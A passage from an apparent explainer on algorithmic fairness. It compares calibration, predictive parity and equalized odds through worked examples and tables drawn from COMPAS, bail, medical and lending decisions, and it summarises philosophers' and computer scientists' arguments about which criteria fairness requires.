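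| True positive rate | 300 of 400 = 75% | 300 of 600 = 50% | 150 of 300 = 50% |

The decisions now satisfy equalized odds exactly, yet the rule still flags the same 500 people in A and is still wrong about the same 200. If the original error rates proved that the rule was unfair to A, then adding 1,000 low-risk people made it fair.

Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. How a court treats people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold, shows whether it holds both groups to the same standard, but error rates also include everyone far from the margin. The legal scholar Ian Ayres described the problem in 2002, in work on racial disparities in policing.

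*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives a more realistic version. Suppose prosecutors start pursuing minor drug offences, mostly against black people, and courts release these defendants before trial because they are unlikely to be violent. The false positive rate for black defendants falls because the group now includes more harmless people whom the court releases. An auditor would record an improvement, even though the policy has arguably hurt black people.

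Northpointe's preferred measure, positive predictive value, has the same problem. It is an average over everyone flagged, so it will differ between groups even under a single threshold if one group's flagged members are mostly far above the threshold and the other's are just above it. The difference doesn't appear in the worked example because everyone flagged there has the same score.

One reply is that the distribution of risk in a group depends partly on people's choices. A group's base rate doesn't depend on the inputs to a score, but the spread of estimated risks around that base rate does. Better inputs move people's scores towards 0 or 1, so a gap in error rates may come from a developer's choice to leave an input out. Police and prosecutors also influence the distribution when they decide whom to arrest and charge, as the drug example shows.

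This reply gives an auditor a reason to investigate an unequal error rate, but it doesn't make the rate a measure of unfairness. The 200 people wrongly flagged in A may well have a complaint. If so, they had it both before and after the newcomers arrived, even though the error rates changed from very unequal to identical.

### A fair predictor that fails ten tests

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden turned this kind of reasoning into a general argument. He describes people who each receive a coin at random. The coins are biased, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. Each person then goes at random into one of two rooms.

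The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the number on each label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores which room the person is in, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well. Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

Suppose the coins are distributed as follows and land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate:

- **Room 1:** 12 people have coins labelled 0.75, and 9 of them get heads. Another 8 have coins labelled 0.125, and 1 of them gets heads.
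- **Room 2:** 10 people have coins labelled 0.6, and 6 of them get heads. Another 10 have coins labelled 0.4, and 4 of them get heads.

Half of the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Hedden then checks ten criteria that researchers have proposed:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
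| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| Correct among predictions of tails | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong predictions overall | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The predictor satisfies calibration within groups but violates the other ten criteria. Each of those requires some measure to be equal across the two rooms, and the measures differ because the coins in room 1 are more heavily biased and so easier to predict. Since the predictor is fair, Hedden concludes that none of the ten criteria is necessary for fairness. The ten include equal positive predictive values, so the argument supports calibrated scores but not the predictive parity that Northpointe claimed for COMPAS.

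Someone might object that guesses about coins can't be unfair because they affect nobody. Hedden answers that anyone who says this already accepts the main point, that the predictor is fair. And even if prizes depended on the predictions, the predictor still wouldn't treat anyone differently because of their room.

The rooms in this example are very small. If they held thousands of people, a random split would put almost the same mix of coins in each room, and all ten measures would nearly match. A large gap between large groups therefore needs an explanation other than chance, though the explanation may lie outside the predictor. Hedden accepts that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar distributions of risk, and that failing one of the ten tests may be some evidence of unfairness. He claims only that failing a test doesn't in itself make a predictor unfair.

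### Why people may be different from coins

Anyone could check a coin's labelled chance of landing heads by tossing that coin a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant over and over. *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this difference is morally important, because a tool such as COMPAS has to predict what a defendant will do from the records of other defendants.

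Car insurance can be priced with two kinds of model. One learns only from a customer's own driving. The other learns from many drivers and charges a customer more if people of the same age and sex cause more accidents. Under the second model, a careful driver can pay more because of what others did. Many philosophers believe there is a duty to treat people as individuals, though other duties can outweigh it. If they are right, predictions based on other people always need a justification, such as a large benefit to public safety.

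Viganò and colleagues suggest that a large benefit may not be enough unless the harm of mistaken predictions is also spread proportionately between groups. Equalized odds might be the condition that ensures this. It could then be necessary for COMPAS even though it isn't necessary for coins.

They show only that this could be true, and they don't claim to know which criterion makes the harm proportionate. Other philosophers reject the duty they start from, arguing that all evidence about individuals depends on generalisations.

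Hedden's paper also contains a partial answer. If we randomly assign the people scored by any calibrated reoffending algorithm to two rooms, the error rates may differ between the rooms, yet the algorithm isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. This holds even if the algorithm was trained on other people's records. So fairness doesn't require equal error rates for every way of dividing people up, even when an algorithm predicts from other people's data.

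Hedden acknowledges that rooms also differ from races in having no history of oppression and no influence on how people behave. A defender of equalized odds can therefore say that it is required only for groups with such a history. The coin example can't refute this narrower claim, but its defenders have to explain why that history makes equal error rates the right remedy, since unequal error rates alone don't show that the predictor is unfair.

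### Whether calibration is necessary, sufficient or neither

Calibration is not sufficient for fairness. Hedden thinks fairness may also depend on what information an algorithm uses, which comparing scores with outcomes cannot reveal. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is more sceptical and argues that the statistical properties of algorithms are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. On this view, an audit has to examine the organisation that uses the algorithm.

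Whether calibration is necessary for fairness is harder to settle. The coin example can't show that it is, because one fair predictor being calibrated doesn't prove that every fair predictor must be. Hedden says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary, arguing that a score should mean the same thing for each group. Hu disputes this argument. Hedden also suggests that fairness may require only sufficiency, and that matching the actual outcome rate is a matter of accuracy. The inflated scores of 0.9 and 0.3 fit this distinction, since they mislead a court about A and B in the same way.

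Requiring calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in room 1 land heads 10% of the time and those in room 2 land heads 30% of the time. The only way to give calibrated scores is to use the room. If fairness prohibited using the room, calibration couldn't be necessary for fairness. Hedden would rather give up the prohibition, but a prison service that wanted to put race into its risk scores might not be allowed to.

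The philosopher Benjamin Eva offers a counterexample, which Hu reproduces. An algorithm scores four equally large sets of drivers by their credit rating alone:

| | Actual risk | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

Young drivers are riskier than old ones among those who score 5%, but less risky among those who score 10%. The scores therefore fail sufficiency as well as calibration. But the average risk is 3.75% and the average score 7.5% in both age groups, so Eva considers the algorithm fair to young and old. Hu doubts this, because credit ratings don't predict the risk of young drivers, and those with bad credit get a higher score for no reason. It doesn't help them that other young drivers score too low compared with the old.

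Other philosophers reject the requirement on different grounds. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that nobody thinks a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. But employers rarely measure calibration, which may be why people don't object when it is missing. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, say that whether fairness requires calibration depends on the case. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which requires that one group be treated worse. In one example, a recommendation system whose scores fail sufficiency leaves one group worse off, so it discriminates. In another, a decision-maker uses scores that also fail sufficiency, but the error rates are equal and neither group is worse off.

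In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a criterion called Spanning, which is weaker than calibration. Every calibrated score meets it, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

Elzayn and Goldin treat fairness as a matter of degree. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For these scores, they add up the miscalibration between groups and the gaps in average score among people with the same outcome, with a weight for each. The total always equals the mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the people with the outcome and its share of the people without it. In the worked example, A has 400 of the 700 people with the outcome and 600 of the 1,300 without it, so the total is:

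0.19 × (57.1% − 46.2%) = 0.021

Because the scores are calibrated in both groups, the total comes entirely from gaps in average scores. A designer could reduce those gaps by accepting some miscalibration, but only more accurate predictions would reduce the total. None of the arguments for calibration justifies ruling out even a small amount of miscalibration, however much it would narrow those gaps.

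These arguments justify requiring any score that people read as a probability to be approximately calibrated, at least for the groups its users can see. Without calibration, users will misjudge risk or have a reason to adjust scores by group. The requirement leaves open how scores should be turned into decisions. Hedden accepts that a court could keep the scores accurate and still set different thresholds for different groups, and mentions a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq to do this for black and white defendants in less serious, non-violent cases. Someone can therefore accept the case for calibrated scores and still want the decisions to have equal error rates.

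## The case for judging by error rates

A court can use calibrated scores to estimate how likely each defendant is to offend, but the scores don't determine whom it should jail. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, uses this distinction to defend error rates. On her account, predictive parity, the measure Northpointe favoured, bears on what a court should believe about a defendant, while error rates, which ProPublica favoured, bear on what the court should do. Fairness is usually about actions, so she considers predictive parity the wrong kind of measure for it.

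Under a threshold rule, what a court should do depends on what it should believe about the defendant's risk, so a score that misstates the risk for one group will lead the court to jail the wrong people. But accurate beliefs don't guarantee fair decisions, so someone who insists on calibrated scores can still want a separate test of the decisions.

### The complaint of someone who would not have reoffended

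Suppose a flag means jail in the worked example. The court then jails 200 of the 600 people in A who would never offend, and 100 of the 700 in B. A harmless person in A can ask why the court wrongly jails people like them more than twice as often as harmless people in B.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari, in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, turn this kind of complaint into a principle. People who are equal in the feature that justifies treating people differently should have the same prospects, whatever social group they belong to. If the only thing that justifies jailing someone is that they would otherwise offend, then all people who would not offend are equal in the relevant way, and false positive rates should be the same across groups.

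The main objection is that nobody knows at the time who the harmless people are. The court can't tell the 200 harmless people in A with a risk of 0.6 from the other 300 with the same risk. If a high risk on the available evidence justifies jail, then people with the same score count as equal, and the court already treats them alike. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on algorithmic fairness similarly points out that the maxim that like cases should be treated alike supports either test, depending on what makes two cases alike.

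The complaint has some force even when no one knows who is innocent. Jurors don't know either, yet most people would object to courts that convicted innocent members of one group twice as often as innocent members of another. A trial differs from a forecast because the defendant is already guilty or innocent. According to the encyclopedia entry, a tool that detects a present fact is right or wrong about each person, whereas a prediction that someone has a 70% chance of offending can be accurate even if that person never does. The complaint is therefore stronger against a test for a disease the patient already has than against a forecast of crime.

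A group's error rate also says little about any one member. Of the 600 harmless people in A, the court jails all 200 who score 0.6 and none of the 400 who score 0.2, so nobody with a known score faces a one-in-three chance. Hu argues that the reference class problem troubles error rates as well as calibration. Suppose a court wrongly jails these shares of harmless defendants, with equal numbers in each cell:

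| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 20% |
| White | 20% | 40% |

In each race and each sex, 30% of harmless people go to jail. But a harmless black man is still twice as likely to go to jail as a harmless white man, and equal rates by race do not justify that difference to him.

### A gap as a warning sign

Hellman makes a more modest claim than ProPublica. She compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, and thinks a difference in that ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness but is not unfair in itself.

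In the worked example, the court makes 200 false alarms and misses 100 offenders in A, or 2 false alarms per miss. In B, it makes 100 false alarms and misses 150 offenders, or about 0.7 per miss. For COMPAS, ProPublica's counts give 1.5 false alarms per miss for black defendants and 0.8 for white defendants.

A court's view of how bad each mistake is determines how many harmless people it will jail to avoid missing one offender. Fairness requires the court to weigh those mistakes the same way for everyone, and the figures for A look like those of a court that cares less about harmless people there. According to the encyclopedia entry, the philosophers Babic and Johnson King similarly think fairness requires equal care for each group, and they treat unequal ratios as prima facie evidence of unequal care.

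But the court in the example weighed the mistakes equally, since it used one threshold for everyone. The ratios differ between the groups because their risks are distributed differently. Hellman accepts that base rates affect the ratio, so she treats it only as evidence.

The philosopher Robert Long agrees that the harm from errors should count equally for each group, but argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that equal false positive rates are morally irrelevant. If a mistake harms one group more, perhaps because its members are poorer and less able to afford excessive bail, he would change that group's threshold, which a court can do without comparing error rates.

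Hellman thinks unequal ratios may point to biased data or to a tool that compounds an earlier injustice. But the ratio is a poor test for biased data. When the records in the worked example missed a quarter of the outcomes in B, they showed 100 false positives and 150 false negatives there, but the true numbers were 50 and 200. The missing outcomes made B's ratio look closer to A's than it was. Accurate data also produce unequal ratios when base rates differ, so this test would flag almost every tool, whether or not it is sound. The ratio is more informative if the auditor first works out how large a gap the base rates alone would produce.

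Hellman's preferred remedy is a more accurate algorithm, and she would let developers use race to build one. Housing instability, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white people than for black people. A tool given each person's race could use housing instability for white people and ignore it for black people. Hellman argues that using a racial classification this way doesn't always count as treating people differently because of race, although many developers assume that the law forbids it. If she is right, the law may be less of an obstacle to recalibrating a tool like PATTERN than it seems. Supporters of calibration could accept her remedy without accepting her argument for it.

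### Counting errors against a person's real chances

The philosopher David Gray Grant makes a stronger claim, that equalized odds is a requirement of fair procedure. To defend it, Grant changes what counts as an error. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At the time of the decision, there is a fact about whether each person qualifies for a given treatment. In a bail case, a defendant qualifies for release if their chance of offending is low enough.
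2. A fair procedure gives people who are equally qualified the same chance of a correct classification, whatever group they belong to.
3. So the error rates should match across groups, with errors counted against what people qualified for instead of what they later did.

Hedden's coin example is not a counterexample to this version. On the usual count, the predictor made errors because some coins didn't land the way they were more likely to. But the predictor was right about which way every coin was more likely to land, so on Grant's count both error rates are zero in both rooms.

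The drawback is that the usual figures are no longer strong evidence of unfairness. ProPublica counted new arrests, not people's chances of offending. If 0.6 and 0.2 in the worked example are people's true chances of offending, and 0.5 is the right threshold, then the rule makes no errors in either group, and the gap in false positive rates (33.3% against 14.3%) is no objection to it.

In the earlier version of the example, half of the 500 people in A who score 0.6 have a risk of 0.9 and half have a risk of 0.3. The 250 with a risk of 0.3 qualify for release, as do the 500 people in A with a risk of 0.2. The court jails 250 of these 750 people, or 33.3%, and none of the 750 people in B who qualify. Grant's test detects the 250 people in A who qualify but are jailed, whom a calibration check would miss.

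Nobody can run the test without knowing each person's true chance. The Kentucky study showed how uncertain such estimates are, and Dawid doubts that a person has one true risk. Grant accepts that people can't always tell whether a procedure is fair. The second premise also rests mainly on judgements about particular cases, and Grant leaves open what deeper principle explains it.

The argument does identify a specific wrong, which Grant calls evidentiary unfairness. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of poor people who are unlikely to reoffend or default on a loan. They live in neighbourhoods where offences and defaults are more common, and they have trouble showing that they differ from their neighbours. The 250 low-risk people in A are in that position if nothing in the court's files distinguishes them from the other 250. Better evidence would help them. Jailing more harmless people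 in B would also narrow the gap, but it would help no one in A.

### Making the decision-maker pay for poor predictions

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning," the 2016 paper that proposed equalized odds, argues that the criterion gives decision-makers a reason to improve their predictions, because more accurate predictions make it easier to meet. It also argues that the criterion keeps decision-makers from leaving a group to bear the harm when predictions for that group are poor.

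Suppose a hospital has 500 places on a treatment programme. It has good data on group A, but knows so little about group B that it gives everyone there a score of 0.3. The scores are calibrated. All 500 places go to people in A who score 0.6, and 300 of them need treatment. If the hospital paid for better data and restored the original scores in B, it could still do no better than fill the programme with people whose risk is 0.6. It would again reach 300 people in need, so it has no reason to spend the money.

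| | Nothing known about B | Original scores in B |
|---|---|---|
| People in need treated, without equalized odds | 300 | 300 |
| People in need treated, with equalized odds | 175 | about 274 |

Equalized odds gives the hospital a reason to collect better data on B. With no information about B, the hospital can only choose people there at random, so those who need treatment are no more likely to get it than those who don't. Equalized odds then requires the same in A. The hospital has to pick a quarter of each group by lot, and reaches 100 people in need in A and 75 in B. With better data on B, it could treat about 99 more people in need.

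But until the hospital gets those data, 125 fewer people in need receive treatment, and the patients suffer rather than the hospital. The incentive works better on a bank, which loses its own money when it lends badly. The incentive also works only if better data exist. If part of the accuracy gap in mortgage lending comes from less stable incomes, as Blattner and Nelson suspect, a lender can't fix that part. A bank that can't improve its predictions for one group may respond to the rule by lending less to everyone.

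### Whether different base rates excuse a gap

The hospital deserves blame because it neglected group B. But a gap in error rates can also arise purely because the base rates differ.

According to the encyclopedia entry, the philosophers Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. The hospital fails this test. COMPAS may well pass it on race, since a model built on the Broward County data ranked black and white defendants about equally well. More accurate predictions would shrink the gap in false positive rates too, but the developer wouldn't be correcting a failure specific to black defendants.

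A court may have reason not to act on the scores even if the developer did nothing wrong. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman argues that if an action will compound an earlier injustice, that is a reason not to do it. Better data help when past injustice has made the data inaccurate. But when it has changed people's actual skills, health or wealth, the data are accurate and improving them won't remove the unfairness.

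On this view, whether the gap between A and B matters depends on why the base rates differ. If they differ only because people in A are younger, a court that jails more of them doesn't compound an earlier harm. But if a city illegally underfunded their schools, and some of them turned to crime as a result, the court adds a second harm to the first. The error rates are identical in both cases, so an auditor has to learn the history from another source.

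The principle also applies to correct predictions. If injustice raised people's risk of offending, then jailing the 300 people in A who would have offended compounds that injustice as surely as jailing the 200 who wouldn't have. Equal false positive rates would leave most of that harm in place. The interests of crime victims, many of whom may have suffered the same injustice, can also outweigh this reason against jailing people.

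### When the person wants an accurate score and when they don't

All of these arguments concern decisions in which one group's gain can be another's loss. Paulus and Kent point out that much of medicine is different, because the patient and the doctor both want an accurate prediction. They call such predictions *non-polar*. For example, a patient deciding whether to take a statin will take a drug they don't need if their risk is overestimated, or go without one they do need if it is underestimated.

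A prediction is *polar* when one end of the scale is always better for the person being assessed. Defendants want low risk scores however dangerous they are, and loan applicants want high credit ratings. In medicine, patients want to rank high on a list for donor organs, and parents want to rank low on a screen for child abuse.

Paulus and Kent think questions of fairness between groups arise only for polar predictions, because only those involve competing claims. For non-polar predictions, they think the model only needs to be unbiased, which developers can mostly check by testing it in each group. When calibration fails in a group with enough data, they suggest adding group membership to the model, letting it change the weight of other inputs, or fitting separate models. They would include race if it predicts an outcome and the other inputs don't capture why. A model without race reflects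 the majority more closely, so its errors tend to fall on minorities.

For polar predictions, they would keep race out even when it improves accuracy, and they consider its use in lending unethical. Hellman, by contrast, wants race in the algorithm, partly to make polar decisions fairer. They also don't recommend equalized odds for these cases. They describe two broad options, either removing race and its proxies from the inputs or adjusting the results between groups, and say that patients, clinicians, payers and others should help choose between them. Their distinction shows when unequal error rates might matter, but not how equal the rates should be.

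### Working out who is worse off

Loi and Heitz reach a similar conclusion by asking whether a way of using scores leaves one group worse off than another.

In their first case, Ann and Bob use a recommendation system to choose films. Each gains 1 from a film they like, loses 1 from a film they dislike, and gets 0 from staying away. With a probability p of liking a film, the expected gain from watching it is:

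p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

So both should watch a film whenever p, their chance of liking it, is above 0.5. If their chances of liking the films are spread evenly from 0 to 1, Ann, whose scores are calibrated, gains an average of 0.25 per recommendation. Suppose Bob's scores are 20 points too high and he doesn't know it. He will then also watch films he has only a 30% to 50% chance of liking, and his average drops to 0.21. If the system inflates men's scores in general this way, it leaves men worse off than women.

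Equal error rates wouldn't protect Bob. Loi and Heitz imagine a system that wrongly recommends films to men and women equally often, but the films wrongly recommended to men have about a 10% chance of pleasing them, while those wrongly recommended to women have about a 40% chance. Each mistake then means a loss of 0.8 for a man and 0.2 for a woman. The example is a direct reply to Hellman, since the meaning of a score affects how well people can act on it.

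In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge sorts defendants into high and low risk, using different thresholds for men and women to equalise the error rates. The labels then fail predictive parity. Loi and Heitz assume that prison harms only people who would not have reoffended. Among those people, the average harm equals the false positive rate, so equal rates mean that neither sex is worse off and the judge doesn't discriminate.

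That result depends heavily on how one counts the harm. Loi and Heitz acknowledge in a footnote that averaging over everyone in the group, instead of only the harmless people, changes the test. One could also drop the assumption that prison does no harm to people who would have reoffended. In the worked example, the choices look like this:

| Who suffers harm from jail | Averaged over | Harm in A | Harm in B | What equal harm requires |
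|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless people only | Harmless people | 33.3% | 14.3% | Equal false positive rates |
| Harmless people only | The whole group | 20% | 10% | Wrongly jailing the same share of each group |
| Everyone jailed | The whole group | 50% | 25% | Jailing the same share of each group |

None of the three requires full equalized odds, because none counts the offenders whom the judge releases. Someone who cares about those offenders' victims would have to add another harm. Loi and Heitz describe their model as simple and reasonable, and accept that other models could lead to different requirements. The case for equal error rates in bail therefore rests on the view that a person who would have offended has no complaint about being jailed. Many people would reject that view for a defendant who has not been tried.

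### The same scores in a clinic and a court

Suppose the outcome in the worked example is a heart attack, and a cheap drug that helps prevent it is worth taking for anyone whose risk is at least 25%. The patients who score 0.6 take it and the others decline. Half of the future heart attacks in B, and a quarter of those in A, happen to people who declined. Paulus and Kent would see no unfairness in this, because every patient made a good choice based on accurate information. Loi and Heitz's first case leads to the same answer. To equalise the rates, doctors would have to pressure people in B to take the drug when they are better off without it, or withhold it from people in A who need it.

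If, however, the records had missed a quarter of the heart attacks in B, the score would be miscalibrated there. The 750 people in B who score 0.2 would really have a risk of 26.7%, and all of them would turn down a drug worth taking. The score would then be unfair under both accounts.

The case changes if the drug is replaced with a programme that would help everyone but has only 750 places, which go to the people who score 0.6. Everyone now wants a high score, which makes the prediction polar. If missing out harms only people who go on to have a heart attack, it harms 25% of them in A and 50% in B. By Loi and Heitz's method, fairness now requires equal true positive rates, although the patients and their scores are the same. Paulus and Kent would agree that the groups have competing claims, but would let those affected decide how large a difference to accept. Closing the gap means giving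 some places to people with a risk of 20% ahead of people with a risk of 60%, so the programme would reach fewer of those who need it.

If the predicted outcome is a new crime and flagged defendants are jailed, the prediction is polar. Under Loi and Heitz's model of harm, false positive rates should then be equal across groups. Paulus and Kent would have the court either clean up the inputs or adjust the results. Neither account gives the court a reason to stop calibrating its scores, and Loi and Heitz note that the judge may need calibrated scores to do the most good overall.

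Some tools serve both kinds of decision. Doctors use the kidney formula to set drug doses, where a patient wants an accurate estimate, and to rank people for transplants, where a patient is better off with a low estimate. If race did improve the estimate, a hospital that strictly followed Paulus and Kent's distinction would include race when setting doses and leave it out when ranking people for transplants, so the same patient would get two different estimates.

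## Set the decision rule

A court or hospital has to turn scores into decisions, whichever test it prefers. If errors are equally harmful for everyone, the best rule applies one threshold to accurate scores, but that rule usually fails both predictive parity and equalized odds. Researchers have worked out the best rule for satisfying each of these tests individually, and a way to combine calibrated scores with equal error rates. All of these methods use each person's group membership, which the law often forbids.

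### One threshold usually breaks predictive parity

The decisions in the worked example satisfy predictive parity only because all the flagged people share one score and everyone else shares another. Suppose instead that some of the people above the threshold score 0.9.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9 (flagged) | 100 people, 90 with the outcome | 150 people, 135 with the outcome |
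| Score 0.6 (flagged) | 400 people, 240 with the outcome | 100 people, 60 with the outcome |
| Score 0.2 (not flagged) | 500 people, 100 with the outcome | 750 people, 150 with the outcome |
| Base rate | 43% | 34.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 330 of 500 = 66% | 195 of 250 = 78% |
| Outcome rate among people not flagged | 20% | 20% |

The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but flagged people have an average risk of 66% in A and 78% in B, because a larger share of flagged people in B scored 0.9 rather than 0.6. An official who sees only the flags can't tell these scores apart and has a reason to treat flagged people in B as more dangerous, which supporters of calibration wanted to avoid.

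Separation doesn't have this problem. If a score satisfies separation, any single threshold on it gives equal error rates.

The easiest remedy is to report the score with the flag, but this doesn't help if the decision itself has to satisfy predictive parity.

### The best rule that keeps predictive parity

Benger and Ligett solve this problem exactly in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*. They describe a decision rule by two numbers, the outcome rate among the people it flags and the outcome rate among the people it doesn't. Their method has four steps:

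1. Choose what share of a group to flag. Start with the highest score and work down, drawing lots at the last score if it has more people than remaining places. No other way of flagging that share gives a higher outcome rate among flagged people or a lower one among the rest.
2. Repeat this for every possible share. The resulting pairs of numbers form the edge of what is reachable in that group. Rules that make some decisions at random can reach the pairs inside the edge, because randomness pulls both numbers towards the base rate.
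3. Do the same for the other group and find the pairs that both groups can reach. Predictive parity requires the same pair in each.
4. Search the edge of this overlap for the pair with the lowest cost of errors.

In the example, the court can set a rule for A under which 66% of flagged people and 20% of unflagged people have the outcome. It could raise the 66% by flagging fewer of the people who score 0.6, but then the rate among unflagged people would rise above 20%. For B, the court can reach 78% and 20%. Flagging some of the people who score 0.2 as well would lower the 78%, and if the court picks them by lot, the rate among those still unflagged stays at 20%.

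The best common pair is therefore 66% and 20%. The rule flags everyone above the threshold in both groups, plus about 65 of the 750 people in B who score 0.2. Total errors rise from 475 to about 514.

If the court jails everyone it flags, making its flags as unreliable in B as in A would mean jailing 65 more people in B, 52 of whom would never offend, with no clear benefit to anyone.

The court could instead make the flags in A more reliable by flagging only 67 of the 400 people there who score 0.6. The positive predictive value would then be 78% in both groups, but 36% of unflagged people in A would have the outcome, compared with 20% in B. This rule satisfies predictive parity only in the looser sense of equal positive predictive values.

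Sometimes the groups can't share the same pair of outcome rates, one among flagged people and one among unflagged people. The rate among flagged people has to be above both groups' base rates, and the rate among unflagged people has to be below both. If the scores aren't informative enough for that, only degenerate rules remain, such as flagging everyone in A and nobody in B. This technically satisfies sufficiency, since B has no flagged people to compare with those in A. A shared pair is harder to find when there are more groups.

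### Predictive parity on real data

Benger and Ligett tested their method on American credit scores and on COMPAS. For COMPAS, they used the pooled reoffending rates described earlier as probabilities. They also looked for the rule that comes closest to equalized odds while keeping predictive parity.

| | Credit scores | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a threshold of 50% for everyone | 88.2% | 66.3% |
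| Accuracy of the best rule with predictive parity | 86.8% | 65.6% |
| Accuracy of the rule closest to equalized odds | 86.6% | 65.3% |

The loss of accuracy is small, but it falls on black applicants. With a threshold of 50%, 91% of approved white applicants repay, compared with 79% of approved black applicants. The fair rule raises the second figure to 91% by setting a stricter threshold for black applicants, so it refuses some who are more likely than not to repay.

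For COMPAS, the best rule flags every black defendant who scores 5 or more. For white defendants it must make some decisions at random, and the nearest simple rule would flag scores of 6 or more. Black defendants therefore face the stricter standard here too. Benger and Ligett's figures imply that the false positive rate would rise from about 31% to 42% for black defendants and stay near 14% for white defendants.

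Even their rule closest to equalized odds would, by the same calculation, flag about 63% of black reoffenders but only 23% of white ones. With a single 50% threshold, those figures are 63% and 38%, so requiring predictive parity moves COMPAS further from equal error rates.

The gaps can also narrow. In the example with scores of 0.9, the 65 extra flags in B reduce the gap in false positive rates from 21 points to 13, and the gap in true positive rates from 20 to 16.

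The method assumes the scores are calibrated in each group. If no score is off by more than 2 points, the groups' predictive values can differ by at most 4 points. On census data from California, where the researchers had to estimate the calibration, the average gap in positive predictive value between men and women fell from 3.6 points to 0.5. Accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7%.

### The best rule with equalized odds

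In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and a method for achieving it. Their method uses each person's score and group to adjust the decisions, without changing the score itself.

It starts from each group's ROC curve, the curve whose area is the AUROC. The curve shows the false positive rate (horizontal axis) and true positive rate (vertical axis) at every threshold. In the original worked example, with scores of only 0.6 and 0.2, each group has three points:

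| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Flag people who score 0.6 | 33.3%, 75% | 14.3%, 50% |
| Flag everyone | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

A rule that flags some people at random can reach any point on the straight lines between these points. For example, flagging a random half of the people in A who score 0.6 gives a false positive rate of 16.7% and a true positive rate of 37.5%. With more randomness, the rule can reach any point between these lines and the diagonal, where it is no better than guessing.

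Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate, so they must share a point that isn't above either group's ROC curve. The best point depends on how much each kind of error matters, but it always lies on whichever curve is lower. At each false positive rate, the group with the less accurate predictions therefore limits the true positive rate for both.

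The curves cross where A's first line meets B's second:

- A: true positive rate = 2.25 × false positive rate
- B: true positive rate = 0.5 + 0.583 × (false positive rate − 0.143)

Both hold at a false positive rate of 25% and a true positive rate of 56.25%. If the two kinds of error count equally, this is the best common point.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 0.6 | 375 of 500 | All 250 |
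| Flagged at 0.2 | None | About 94 of 750 |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 56.25% | 56.25% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 49% |
| Outcome rate among people not flagged | 28% | 20% |

The rule skips a quarter of the people in A who score 0.6 and flags one in eight of the people in B who score 0.2. Errors rise from 550 to about 631 among 2,000 people. A flag also no longer indicates the same probability of the outcome in both groups.

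A small change in how the two errors are weighted can make the best rule with equalized odds useless. Suppose a court considers a false alarm 1.3 times as bad as a miss. An ordinary threshold rule would still flag everyone who scores 0.6, because the threshold would be 1.3 / 2.3, or about 0.57. But the best rule with equalized odds would flag nobody, which satisfies the criterion because both error rates are then the same in each group.

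Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, which requires only equal true positive rates. They have in mind outcomes such as repaying a loan, where the people who will repay are the ones who deserve approval. In the worked example, the rule that meets this criterion with the fewest errors flags two-thirds of the people in A who score 0.6 and leaves B unchanged. Both true positive rates are then 50%, and there are about 583 errors. If a flag means treatment, this rule takes treatment away from 100 people in A who need it without treating any more people in B.

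If the score gives the exact risk for every combination of inputs and group, the best rule with equalized odds needs only the score and the group, so retraining the model would not improve it. Hardt and colleagues show that if the score is slightly off, the resulting rule is at most slightly worse than the best one.

### Problems with lotteries

The rules above all use a lottery to decide among people with the same score. This is less necessary when scores can take many values. Equal opportunity then needs only a separate fixed threshold for each group. Equalized odds generally still needs a lottery, because two groups' smooth ROC curves may cross only at their ends or where the trade-off between errors is poor.

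*Attainability and Optimality* (2022) points out that people can defeat such a lottery. If a bank flips a coin for applicants with middling scores and reruns the model for anyone who asks, an applicant can keep asking until the answer is yes. In the worked example, someone in B with a score of 0.2 has a one-in-eight chance of a flag on a single try and about a one-in-two chance over five tries. If everyone kept trying, the lower threshold would become the only one and error rates would no longer be equal. To prevent this, the bank would have to draw once for each person and keep the result.

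A lottery is also hard to explain to the person who loses it. The court would release some people in A and jail others with the same score, and the only reason it could give them is chance.

### The same correction can remove profiling or create it

Hardt and colleagues describe two situations that produce identical statistics.

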